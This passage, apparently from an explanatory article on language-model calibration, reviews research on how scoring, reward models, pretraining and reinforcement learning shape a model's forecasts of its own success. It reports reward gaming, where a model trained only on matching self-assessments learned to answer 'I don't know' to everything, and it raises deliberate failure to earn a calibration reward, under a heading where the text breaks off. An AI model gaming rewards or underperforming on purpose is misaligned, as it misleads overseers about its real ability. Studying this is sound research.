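This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering is better than abstaining only above the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 points for 0.75, which appears to be a mistake, because that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering at a threshold of 0.75, but loses 1 point on average at 0.9.

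To do well at many thresholds, a model must estimate its chance of being right well, though it never has to state a number. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the penalties. They expect little from new tests designed to catch made-up facts, because developers would still optimize for the existing ones.

The proof is about the scoring and doesn't show that 0/1 scoring made any particular model overconfident. That is a plausible conjecture, because AI companies compete on these benchmarks and train models with outcome rewards that are also pass-or-fail.

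The incentive to guess would also explain only part of the problem. Under 0/1 scoring, a model should always answer, but it loses no points by adding that the answer is probably wrong. GPT-5 did something similar when it wrote that it didn't know Intel's share price and then picked the right one. The incentive can explain why a coding agent submits a patch that it has little reason to trust, but not why it then gives the patch a 73% chance of success.

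### Reward models that prefer confidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may better explain the 73%. In RLHF, people compare two responses and choose the better one, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to score responses as those people would. Reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses that sound certain, the language model will learn to sound certain.

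Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this preference in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They attached invented confidence scores from 0 to 10 to responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. When two responses were identical except for the score, the reward models consistently rated the one with high confidence higher, whether the response was good or bad. When the better of two different responses had a low score and the worse one a high score, the reward models rated the worse response higher far more often than they did without scores.

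Human raters may not have caused this preference directly. The data for training reward models rarely contain stated confidence scores, so the reward models must have learned it some other way, perhaps from the wording of responses that people liked.

Whether the preference makes language models overconfident is a separate question. Leng and colleagues compared two models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a wide range of confidence scores before the training and mostly high scores after it. The researchers then ran the training themselves. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, CommonsenseQA of everyday multiple-choice questions, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions.

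| Training | GSM8K: ECE | GSM8K: AUROC | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| PPO-M (corrected reward model) | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
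| PPO-C (corrected reward) | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama, expected calibration error (ECE) fell after ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons, across six datasets and two ways of answering. These figures don't support their statement that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. The model was never asked for a confidence score during ordinary PPO, so the reward model had no such scores to reward.

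The stronger evidence comes from the version in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, and the uncorrected reward model judged the whole response, including the score. Llama's AUROC then fell on all six datasets, to between 0.50 and 0.52. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 10.46% and its ECE was 0.8954. These add up to 1, which means the model gave practically every answer a confidence score of 100%.

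Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. For PPO-M, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for what is left, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. With stated confidence $s$ between 0 and 1, the final reward is

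$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

If a response scores one point above the average, complete confidence adds a point and zero confidence takes one away. If it scores one point below, these effects reverse.

Both remedies lowered the ECE, and accuracy stayed about the same. They helped discrimination much less, and no trained version of either model (the other was Mistral-7B) reached an AUROC of 0.7. The PPO-C formula also has the same flaw as the absolute error. It is linear in $s$, so a model does best by stating 1 when it expects an above-average reward and 0 when it expects a below-average one, even if its honest confidence is 0.7.

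The best-known example of post-training changing calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. But charts in the report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the probabilities it gave to the options A, B, C and D closely matched its accuracy before RLHF and matched it less closely afterward. OpenAI disclosed few details of the training, so outsiders can't tell which part of it made the calibration worse.

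Later OpenAI models also tend to have very high confidence. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o had a raw confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did on 45.7%. The researchers could still correct GPT-4o's confidence, bringing its ECE to 4.8% or less on every benchmark.

### Old descriptions of other models

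Variengien suspects that models base their self-descriptions on the earlier AI systems in their training text, which would explain some poor forecasts. Most of those systems were weaker, and later training doesn't necessarily update a model's self-description.

Models confuse themselves with other models. Liang (2025) notes in *The Identity Crisis* that GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 at launch and that DeepSeek's R1 can claim to be GPT-4. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models guessed which of them had written a text, and they mostly guessed a few well-known families, including GPT. But these mistakes don't prove that models mispredict their own success, because a model could be wrong about its name and still recognize a math problem it can't solve.

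Variengien's quick experiments, in which recent models underestimated their overall capability, fit this explanation better. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) also fits it better, as it found that models described their own behavior no more accurately than they described the behavior of AI assistants in general.

The explanation remains a conjecture, and it predicts the wrong error for coding agents. A model that forecasts its success as if it were a weaker predecessor should overestimate how often it fails, but the agents in the studies by Barkan and Kaddour underestimated it. Researchers could test the explanation directly by collecting a model's forecasts at several points in one training run. If the explanation is right, the forecasts should lag behind the success rate as it rises.

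### Forecasts that training throws away

Some training algorithms produce the forecasts that the finished model lacks. PPO normally trains a *value network* alongside the language model. At each point in a response, the value network predicts the reward the response will earn, and PPO reinforces responses that turn out better than predicted.

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward that the value network predicts is the probability of success. The network learns by reducing its squared error, so it in effect trains on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. Developers often add other terms to the reward, such as a penalty for straying too far from the original model, and the prediction is then no longer purely a probability of success. After training, they usually discard the value network's predictions and keep the language model, which never had to put those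 predictions into words.

GRPO has no value network, but its group averages also estimate the model's success rate. With six rollouts and a true success rate of one third, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.19. This is noisy for a single task, but a model trained on such estimates across thousands of tasks could average out much of the noise.

GRPO also discards some results that would be useful for learning to forecast success. If all six rollouts fail, the average reward is 0 and every rollout scores average, so the group has no effect on the model's solutions. The same happens if all six succeed. Yet six failures out of six are good evidence that the model should forecast a low chance of success on that kind of task.

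It follows from how the algorithms work that ordinary training doesn't teach the model to state these estimates, but only experiments can show how much a model would gain from learning to state them. PPO-C judges the model's stated confidence using a running average of rewards, but this average covers all tasks, so it doesn't show which ones are hard. Hathidara's method uses the success rate of each group and brought a moderate gain.

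### What pretraining teaches

The strongest objection to all of this comes from pretraining, which does reward accurate probabilities. If a model gives probability $q$ to the token that actually comes next, its loss is $-\log q$. Suppose that a particular token comes next with true probability $p$, and treat all other tokens as one alternative. The expected loss is then

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

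which is smallest when $q=p$. Next-token prediction is therefore a proper scoring rule, and the good calibration of GPT-4 before reinforcement learning is what one would expect from it.

A single token seldom contains a whole answer, though. A model can answer the question about the capital of France with "Paris" or "It's Paris", and its probability for the meaning of an answer may not be calibrated even if its token probabilities are. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share, a measure of output consistency, as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%, and the model is calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has 70% confidence.

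They ran more than 650 of these evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of math problems. Nearly all the *base models*, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining removes errors that are easy to correct. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but only 60% accurate. It could reduce its loss by slightly lowering the probability of its top answer to those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

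The rest of the explanation is a conjecture with experimental support. To make the adjustment, a model must already have information about how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word, and pretraining must find the improvement. In a test of this conjecture, small add-ons to several Qwen models were trained to predict the distribution of each model's own answers to math questions. Models whose add-ons learned this easily were also better calibrated.

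Learning to predict text gives a model information about when it will be wrong, even without training for that purpose. But this information lies in how much its answers vary, and a user who asks once sees only one answer. A base model that doesn't know someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which accurately reflects its uncertainty, and then print one of them with no more sign of doubt than if it knew the date. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) formalizes this point, arguing that a model that predicts text well should be expected to make up some facts even under ideal conditions.

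A proper scoring rule for text rewards a model for predicting the text accurately, not for stating accurate forecasts. When "I'm 90% sure" appears in the training data, it expresses the writer's confidence. A model that predicts those words perfectly has learned how sure people say they are, which may have little to do with its own chance of success.

Post-training can also damage the calibration that pretraining produced. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences was clearly worse. This fits their theory, because fine-tuning on examples keeps pretraining's loss function while preference training replaces it. However, the result comes from one family of models.

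Fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to cause poor calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found that, after fine-tuning, calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

### Whether reasoning helps

Post-training doesn't always worsen a model's forecasts. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning. This held even when the other models got a second round of prompting or more detailed instructions for estimating their confidence.

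However, some of the reasoning models rarely considered their confidence unless the researchers forced them to before answering. For those models, the result is better evidence of what reasoning makes possible than of what users will see by default. The models also made these forecasts after they had reasoned their way to an answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues got the opposite result with their own measure. Base models that were well calibrated on math problems when they answered immediately became badly calibrated when they reasoned first. They were underconfident. On the grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of them. The researchers had predicted that reasoning would break calibration, because a model that has to work out its answer can't predict it beforehand.

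The two results are compatible because reasoning can make it harder for a model to predict its answers before it starts, and still help it judge an answer once it has one. A user deciding whether to give a model a task needs the forecast made beforehand, which reasoning doesn't obviously improve. In the setups that Barkan and colleagues tested on long coding tasks, reasoning didn't reliably improve the model's assessments either.

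### How much of the claim survives

Models do learn something about their failures from ordinary training. Base models give more varied answers to questions they are more likely to get wrong, and the variation closely matches their error rate. However, an outcome reward gives a model no direct incentive to state its chance of success accurately. This follows from the definition of the reward, so it is true of models of any size, but it doesn't show how bad the forecasts will be. Reward models' tendency to score highly confident responses higher has the best experimental support of the mechanisms that could make the forecasts worse, though even that evidence comes mainly from small models answering short questions.

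Base models' good calibration is also least likely to carry over to agents. Nakkiran and colleagues found it on questions that a model can answer at once, but a coding agent can't predict what its patch will look like before it has read the code. Agents also go through the post-training that can damage calibration. However, a developer who wants to train a model directly to forecast its own success already has most of the necessary data, since every graded rollout records whether the model succeeded.

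## Can a model be taught from a record of its own successes and failures?

A developer can teach a model to forecast its own success by training it on its own graded answers. The forecasts usually become good for questions like those in the training set. On other kinds of questions, the model often still assigns higher probabilities to its successes than to its failures, but those probabilities can be far off.

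### From graded answers to a forecast

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and set some aside for testing.
2. Have the model answer each question many times.
3. Grade each answer as right or wrong.
4. Label each question with the share of its answers that were right.
5. Train the model, or a probe, to output this label from the question alone.

Suppose that a model answers a question 30 times and gets 12 right. The label is 12/30, or 0.4. Kadavath and colleagues turned each such result into 30 training examples. Here, 12 of them would pair the question with "I know" and 18 would pair it with "I don't know". If the model forecasts a chance of success $c$, its total loss on these examples is

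$$-12\log c-18\log(1-c).$$

The loss is smallest at $c=0.4$, where its slope, $-12/c+18/(1-c)$, is zero. With natural logarithms, the average loss per example is 0.67 for a forecast of 0.4 and 1.42 for a forecast of 0.9.

With 30 answers, the label in this case has a standard error of about 0.09. Much of this noise averages out over thousands of questions, as it does with GRPO's small groups. Kadavath and colleagues found that unusually large batches, with 7,680 examples per update, helped. In principle, one answer per question would be enough, because labels of 0 or 1 average out to the success rate over many similar questions.

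### Asking first, then training

Before training any forecaster, Kadavath and colleagues asked Anthropic models whether their own answers were true. P(True), the probability a model gave that its answer was true, was noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones in the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, but it was poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, almost every answer got more than 50%, whether right or wrong. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt improved calibration a lot, but improved the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones much less.

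Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped. For example, if the model is asked who the third US president was and its five answers are Monroe, Jefferson twice, Adams and Washington, the disagreement suggests that it is unsure. The method worked well for short answers and less well for code and long math solutions.

P(True) can only be used once there is an answer to evaluate, so it can't forecast success in advance. For that, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) using the procedure above. They first trained it only on trivia questions from TriviaQA, and then on four kinds of tasks together: trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a story (LAMBADA) and writing Python functions. Neither training set included the math word problems of GSM8K. The table shows the results for the largest model, where a question counts as a success if the model answered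 it correctly in more than half of its attempts.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
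| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model was even better at ranking arithmetic questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly than at ranking trivia questions. But its probability estimates for arithmetic were much less accurate than after training that included arithmetic, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.042 (lower is better).

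Calibration was worst on the missing-word questions. The model gave almost all of them a low chance of success, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 0.5. Including such questions in the training fixed the problem. The broader training improved discrimination on the math problems, which the model never trained on, but the forecasts went from mostly too low to too high. A developer who uses a trained forecaster on a new kind of task should therefore expect to need at least some graded examples from that task to correct the forecasts.

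### Source texts and hints

P(IK) also responded to information that was not in the training data. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the forecast rose to 78%. Across TriviaQA, short articles raised the forecasts more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text.

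For the math problems, the researchers supplied part or all of a worked solution as a hint. The model usually forecast a higher chance of success when they showed more of the solution. Hints with mistakes still raised the forecast, but less than correct ones did. Hints for a different problem lowered it.

These results are evidence against the idea that the model had only memorized which topics it does badly on, since the topic is the same with and without the article. They don't show that the forecasts depend on anything particular to this model, because a helpful article would make the question easier for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested for such a dependence separately by comparing two models, and found only a small difference.

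### Confidence in words

P(IK) is a number from an extra output of the network, so it doesn't appear in the model's text. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to respond to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and dropped the idea.

A few weeks earlier, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, had trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to do something similar. GPT-3 answered an arithmetic question and then stated its confidence, either as a percentage or as one of five words. The forecasts were therefore after-the-fact assessments. (Oddly, the five words worked slightly better when they were arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" than when they ran from "lowest" to "highest".)

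The labels in this experiment were coarser than those for P(IK). Lin and colleagues sorted the questions into types, such as adding two three-digit numbers, and labeled each question with GPT-3's success rate on 100 questions of its type. They admit that this can produce poor labels. For example, if GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications, even "10 × 10 = 100" gets a low label.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, using about 10,000 examples of addition, subtraction and similar tasks, and tested it on two other sets of questions. The first set had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 on this set, against 0.341 for a constant forecast chosen on the training questions (lower is better). The second set was mainly multiplication and division. Stated confidence scored 0.155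 there, the constant scored 0.153, and the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its answer before this training scored 0.104. Lin and colleagues conclude that the training generalized reasonably well to both sets. On the second set, however, stated confidence did no better than the constant.

They also checked whether GPT-3 had simply learned that long numbers are hard. In a separate comparison, they tested it against a small statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On the questions with several answers, GPT-3 scored 0.290 and the small model scored 0.297, where lower is better. The gap was larger on multiplication and division, where GPT-3 scored 0.127 and the small model scored 0.177. GPT-3 had learned something beyond these rules of thumb, though the questions with several answers give little evidence of it.

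GPT-3 probably contained much of the information it needed to predict its own errors before fine-tuning. When Lin and colleagues put 50 examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights, it was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. Fifty examples cover only a tiny part of the possible arithmetic questions, so they are unlikely to have taught the model from scratch which ones it gets wrong.

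### How many graded answers are enough

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the methods that need no training. More data kept helping, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 examples, and 1,000 were almost as useful as 20,000.

The experiments used LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat versions of all three. Each model answered every question once, and the forecaster was given the question together with the answer. The training questions came from 16 existing benchmarks, and the test was the MMLU exam, both in its usual multiple-choice form and without the choices.

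Kapoor and colleagues compared a probe on the frozen model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones that change how the network processes the text. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions. For questions without choices, the researchers needed LoRA and a prompt that asked whether the answer was correct. Even their weakest model trained this way forecast better than much stronger models that they had only prompted.

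During training, the researchers added a penalty for moving the model's predictions away from those of the original model. The penalty mainly improved calibration. On average over the six models, it cut the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% and raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.716.

To find out what the forecasters had learned, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the training after replacing each of the model's answers with a wrong one. They kept the original grades, so only the question could help predict the grade. The resulting forecasters did about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than those trained on the real answers. A good part of the skill therefore came from recognizing hard questions, and the rest came from checking the answer, which a forecaster can't do if it predicts before the model answers.

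### Training a yes or a no

Many users want a chatbot to answer when it can and otherwise to say that it doesn't know, rather than give a percentage. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built training data for this from a model's own errors. Llama-2-7b-chat answered each TriviaQA question ten times. If all ten answers were right, the training example paired the question with one of them. Otherwise it paired the question with a standard refusal, in which the model says that it doesn't know enough to answer.

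After the training, the model either answered correctly or rightly refused on up to 78.96% of the test questions. That figure should be compared with the score a model would get by refusing every question, which can be high when the standard for "knowing" is so strict. Supervised training also made the model refuse some questions it could answer. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem with preference training, which showed the model pairs of responses. For questions whose answers the model knew, they marked the right answer as better than a refusal. For the others, they marked a refusal as better than a wrong answer.

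Turning a success rate into a yes-or-no label discards information. If a question counts as known only when the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten, then a question it gets right nine times receives the same label as one it never gets right. The label also depends heavily on luck. If the true success rate is 90%, all ten answers will be right with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so roughly one in three such questions would count as known.

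The developer also has to choose one threshold for everybody. The question with 12 right answers out of 30 might be worth answering for someone who can check the result in a minute, but not for someone who can't check it at all. Unlike a refusal, a forecast of 0.4 lets each of them decide. As a partial remedy, Cheng and colleagues built a dataset for each of ten thresholds and wrote the threshold into the prompt, so that a user could ask the trained model to answer more readily or refuse more often.

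Refusal training can also greatly reduce the number of questions a model answers correctly. R-Tuning is a similar method that trains a model to answer only questions within its estimated knowledge. Park, Meyerson and colleagues applied it to the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026). The model did far better on the measure R-Tuning is meant to improve, but the share of test questions it answered correctly fell from 43% to 21%.

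### Asking "do you know?" separately

Park and colleagues developed a different method, which gives a model each question in two separate conversations. The model answers the question in one and says only whether it knows the answer in the other. Because the conversations are separate, it can't base its claim on an answer it has already written. Cognizant AI Lab's *Training Metacognition in Language Models with Evolution Strategies* (2026), a company summary of the paper, gives the example of a model that names New York as the capital of the United States and separately claims to know the answer.

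It would be misleading to count how often the claim matches the result, because, as in AwarenessBench's yes-or-no test, a model can score well by always giving the same answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement of three commercial models, at 91%, but it said yes to 96% of the questions. Park and colleagues therefore use a measure from psychology called type 2 $d'$. If $H$ is the share of yeses among the questions the model gets right, and $F$ is the share among those it gets wrong, then

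$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model whose claims carry no information has a $d'$ of 0, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect. Gemini's was 0.68, the lowest of the three, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.94 and 0.95. R-Tuning lowered it from 0.44 to −0.24, which means that the model had become slightly more likely to say yes to questions it would get wrong.

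To raise $d'$, Park and colleagues used *evolution strategies*, a way to train a network without calculating how each weight affects the result. In each round, they made 32 copies of the model and added a little random noise to all the weights of each copy. Every copy worked through 256 questions in both forms. It earned a point for each right answer and a point for each claim that matched the result. The model's weights $\theta$ then moved towards the noise of the copies that had scored well:

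$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\hat F_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $\hat F_i$ is the number of standard deviations that copy's score lay above or below the average, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Training ran for 750 rounds.

The point for right answers prevents a form of cheating. When Park and colleagues rewarded the model only for claims that matched whether its answer was right, it learned to answer every question with "I don't know" and to say, truthfully, that it didn't know the answer. With both points, the model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose. If the chance of a right answer is $p$, saying it knows the answer earns $2p$ points on average and saying it doesn't earns 1. This method therefore also has a fixed threshold, since the model should say it knows the answer when $p$ is above 50%.

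The table shows the results of several training methods for Qwen2.5 1.5B on TriviaQA, using the chat version of the model.

| Training | $d'$ | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% |
| Supervised, on yes/no labels | 0.40 | 38.8% |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% |
| Evolution strategies | 0.93 | 41.9% |

The published rates imply that the model said yes to about 58% of the questions it got right, both before and after training with evolution strategies. Among the questions it got wrong, the share it said yes to fell from 50% to 23%. The model had stopped making many of its false claims without saying no to everything.

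Park and colleagues argue that ordinary training is badly suited to this goal because it can't calculate gradients across two separate conversations. Their results weaken that argument, since GRPO achieved about two thirds of the gain that evolution strategies did. They also tuned only one setting of the reinforcement learning methods, so better-tuned versions might come closer. However, GRPO used more than four times as much computing as evolution strategies.

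They also re-ran the method of Kapoor and colleagues on three sizes of Qwen2.5. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it cut the calibration error (ECE) from 73.3% to 2.1% but raised the AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64, whereas evolution strategies raised the AUROC to 0.75. Evolution strategies would therefore be more useful for choosing between tasks, while the method of Kapoor and colleagues would give more trustworthy percentages.

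The improvement partly carried over to other question sets. Models trained on TriviaQA also had a higher $d'$ on three other sets of factual questions. The gains were smaller on grade-school science questions that require some reasoning, where $d'$ ended up between 0.22 and 0.53. Park and colleagues point out that success at a reasoning problem is harder to predict because it depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet.

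### Labels that go out of date

A success rate describes one version of a model. If further training raises the model's success on the example question from 12 out of 30 to 27 out of 30, the old label of 0.4 is too low by 0.5. AI companies keep training their models, so they would have to collect new labels repeatedly. Kapoor and colleagues expect this to be difficult for anyone who wants to build forecasting into the main training, where the labels change while the model learns from them.

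One experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that a model may not need labels for everything it learns. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events, then trained its self-assessment on TriviaQA alone. Its $d'$ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised saying whether it knew them. But the model had learned these facts before the self-assessment training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill would extend to facts learned afterwards, as a developer with outdated labels would need it to.

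### Dependence on the grader

Grading errors also make the labels wrong. For TriviaQA, Cheng and colleagues checked whether the expected answer appeared somewhere in the response, which agrees with human graders about 90% of the time. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were correct, so one wrongly rejected answer is enough to label a known question as one the model should refuse. Such checks can also accept wrong answers. Before Qwen had seen any of the invented facts, it was marked right on 1.45% of the questions because its guesses happened to contain a common keyword.

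A forecaster trained on graded answers learns to predict the grader's verdict. Trivia and arithmetic have answer keys, and programmers can write tests for code. For an open research question or a request for advice, a developer would have to pay experts or rely on another model's judgment. These are also the answers that users find hardest to check.

### Keeping the forecaster separate

Training a model to predict its own success can make it worse at the tasks. Supervised training on yes/no labels lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 42.9% to 38.8%. When Park and colleagues used PPO or GRPO on the model that had learned the invented facts, it forgot nearly all of them before its self-assessment improved. The model kept the facts when trained with evolution strategies instead, and the 3-billion-parameter version's TriviaQA score rose from 36% to 51%, perhaps because it learned to give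 answers in the form the grader accepts.

The safest approach is to leave the model that performs the task unchanged, as a probe does. LoRA's additional weights can also make the forecasts and be switched off while the model performs the task. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as two separate models and would prefer one that does both. The forecaster doesn't have to be a copy of the model it judges. In their tests, Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. This is convenient for developers, but it raises the question of whether these forecasts involve any self-knowledge, which Yax and colleagues have since tested more directly.

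A separate forecaster still needs new labels whenever the working model changes. Reinforcement learning already produces these labels, because it grades rollouts from the current version of the model. A developer who trains the forecasts at the same time doesn't need to collect a new dataset.

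## How can reinforcement learning reward an accurate forecast?

A developer can train a model to solve tasks and forecast its own success at the same time by adding a score for the forecast to the outcome reward. If that score has too much weight, the model can get more reward by failing on purpose and forecasting failure than by making an honest attempt.

### One reward for the answer and the forecast

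Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a forecast $q$ between 0 and 1. The forecast is therefore an after-the-fact assessment. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

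$$R=Y-(q-Y)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single forecast. A right answer scores 1 with a forecast of 1, 0.75 with a forecast of 0.5, and 0 with a forecast of 0. A wrong answer with the same forecasts scores −1, −0.25 and 0.

With RLCR's reward, GRPO can also learn from groups in which every rollout fails, which provide no training signal under an outcome reward. A failed rollout receives −0.01 with a forecast of 0.1 and −0.81 with a forecast of 0.9, so the update makes the lower forecast more likely.

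Many versions of GRPO also divide each rollout's score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is a problem here because it can magnify tiny differences in reward. If two rollouts fail with forecasts of 0.10 and 0.12, their rewards differ by less than 0.005, but the division puts them as far apart as if the forecasts had been 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues left the division out. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which also uses a Brier reward, omits it too and warns that it can lead to extreme updates.

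### What the training changed

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs the model needed for a third of the questions, and both for another third. They tested the model on 1,000 questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other sets of trivia, math, science and everyday questions.

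The table compares RLCR with an ordinary outcome reward. The separate forecaster is a second 7-billion-parameter model that Damani and colleagues trained on the outcome-reward model's graded answers.

| Training | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other sets: correct | Six other sets: AUROC | Six other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
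| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Outcome reward, separate forecaster | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR cost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on HotpotQA, which is well within the margin of error of about 3 points.

The ordinary outcome reward had a mixed effect on calibration error, although the paper claims that it hurts calibration. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because more of the model's answers were right. The ECE matched the 37% of answers that were still wrong, so the model must have forecast close to 100% for nearly every answer. The AUROC dropped to 0.50. On the other six datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

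The outcome-reward model was not trained to give forecasts, and the researchers obtained one by adding an unfinished sentence about confidence to the end of its answer. The separate forecaster is a fairer comparison, and RLCR beat it only slightly on HotpotQA but clearly on the other datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalize better because the model reasons about its uncertainty, because its forecasts must adjust as its answers improve during training, or because the same network both answers and forecasts.

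Telling the trained model to skip its analysis of doubts raised its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and reduced its answers from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the outcome-reward model to write the same kind of analysis only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, not from the instruction to look for doubts.

A simpler reward gives half a point for "I don't know", so answering has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way and then asked it for forecasts, which had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.61. This reward teaches a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, but teaches it little about estimating that chance more precisely.

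The separate forecaster did better on math. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, it had an AUROC of 0.78 on three sets of math problems, compared with 0.67 for RLCR, while both had an ECE of 0.10. RLCR matched the separate forecaster's AUROC when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of careful analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. But on other subjects, this version's accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the examples, because it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding one line to the prompt telling it not to do that raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

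### When failing on purpose pays

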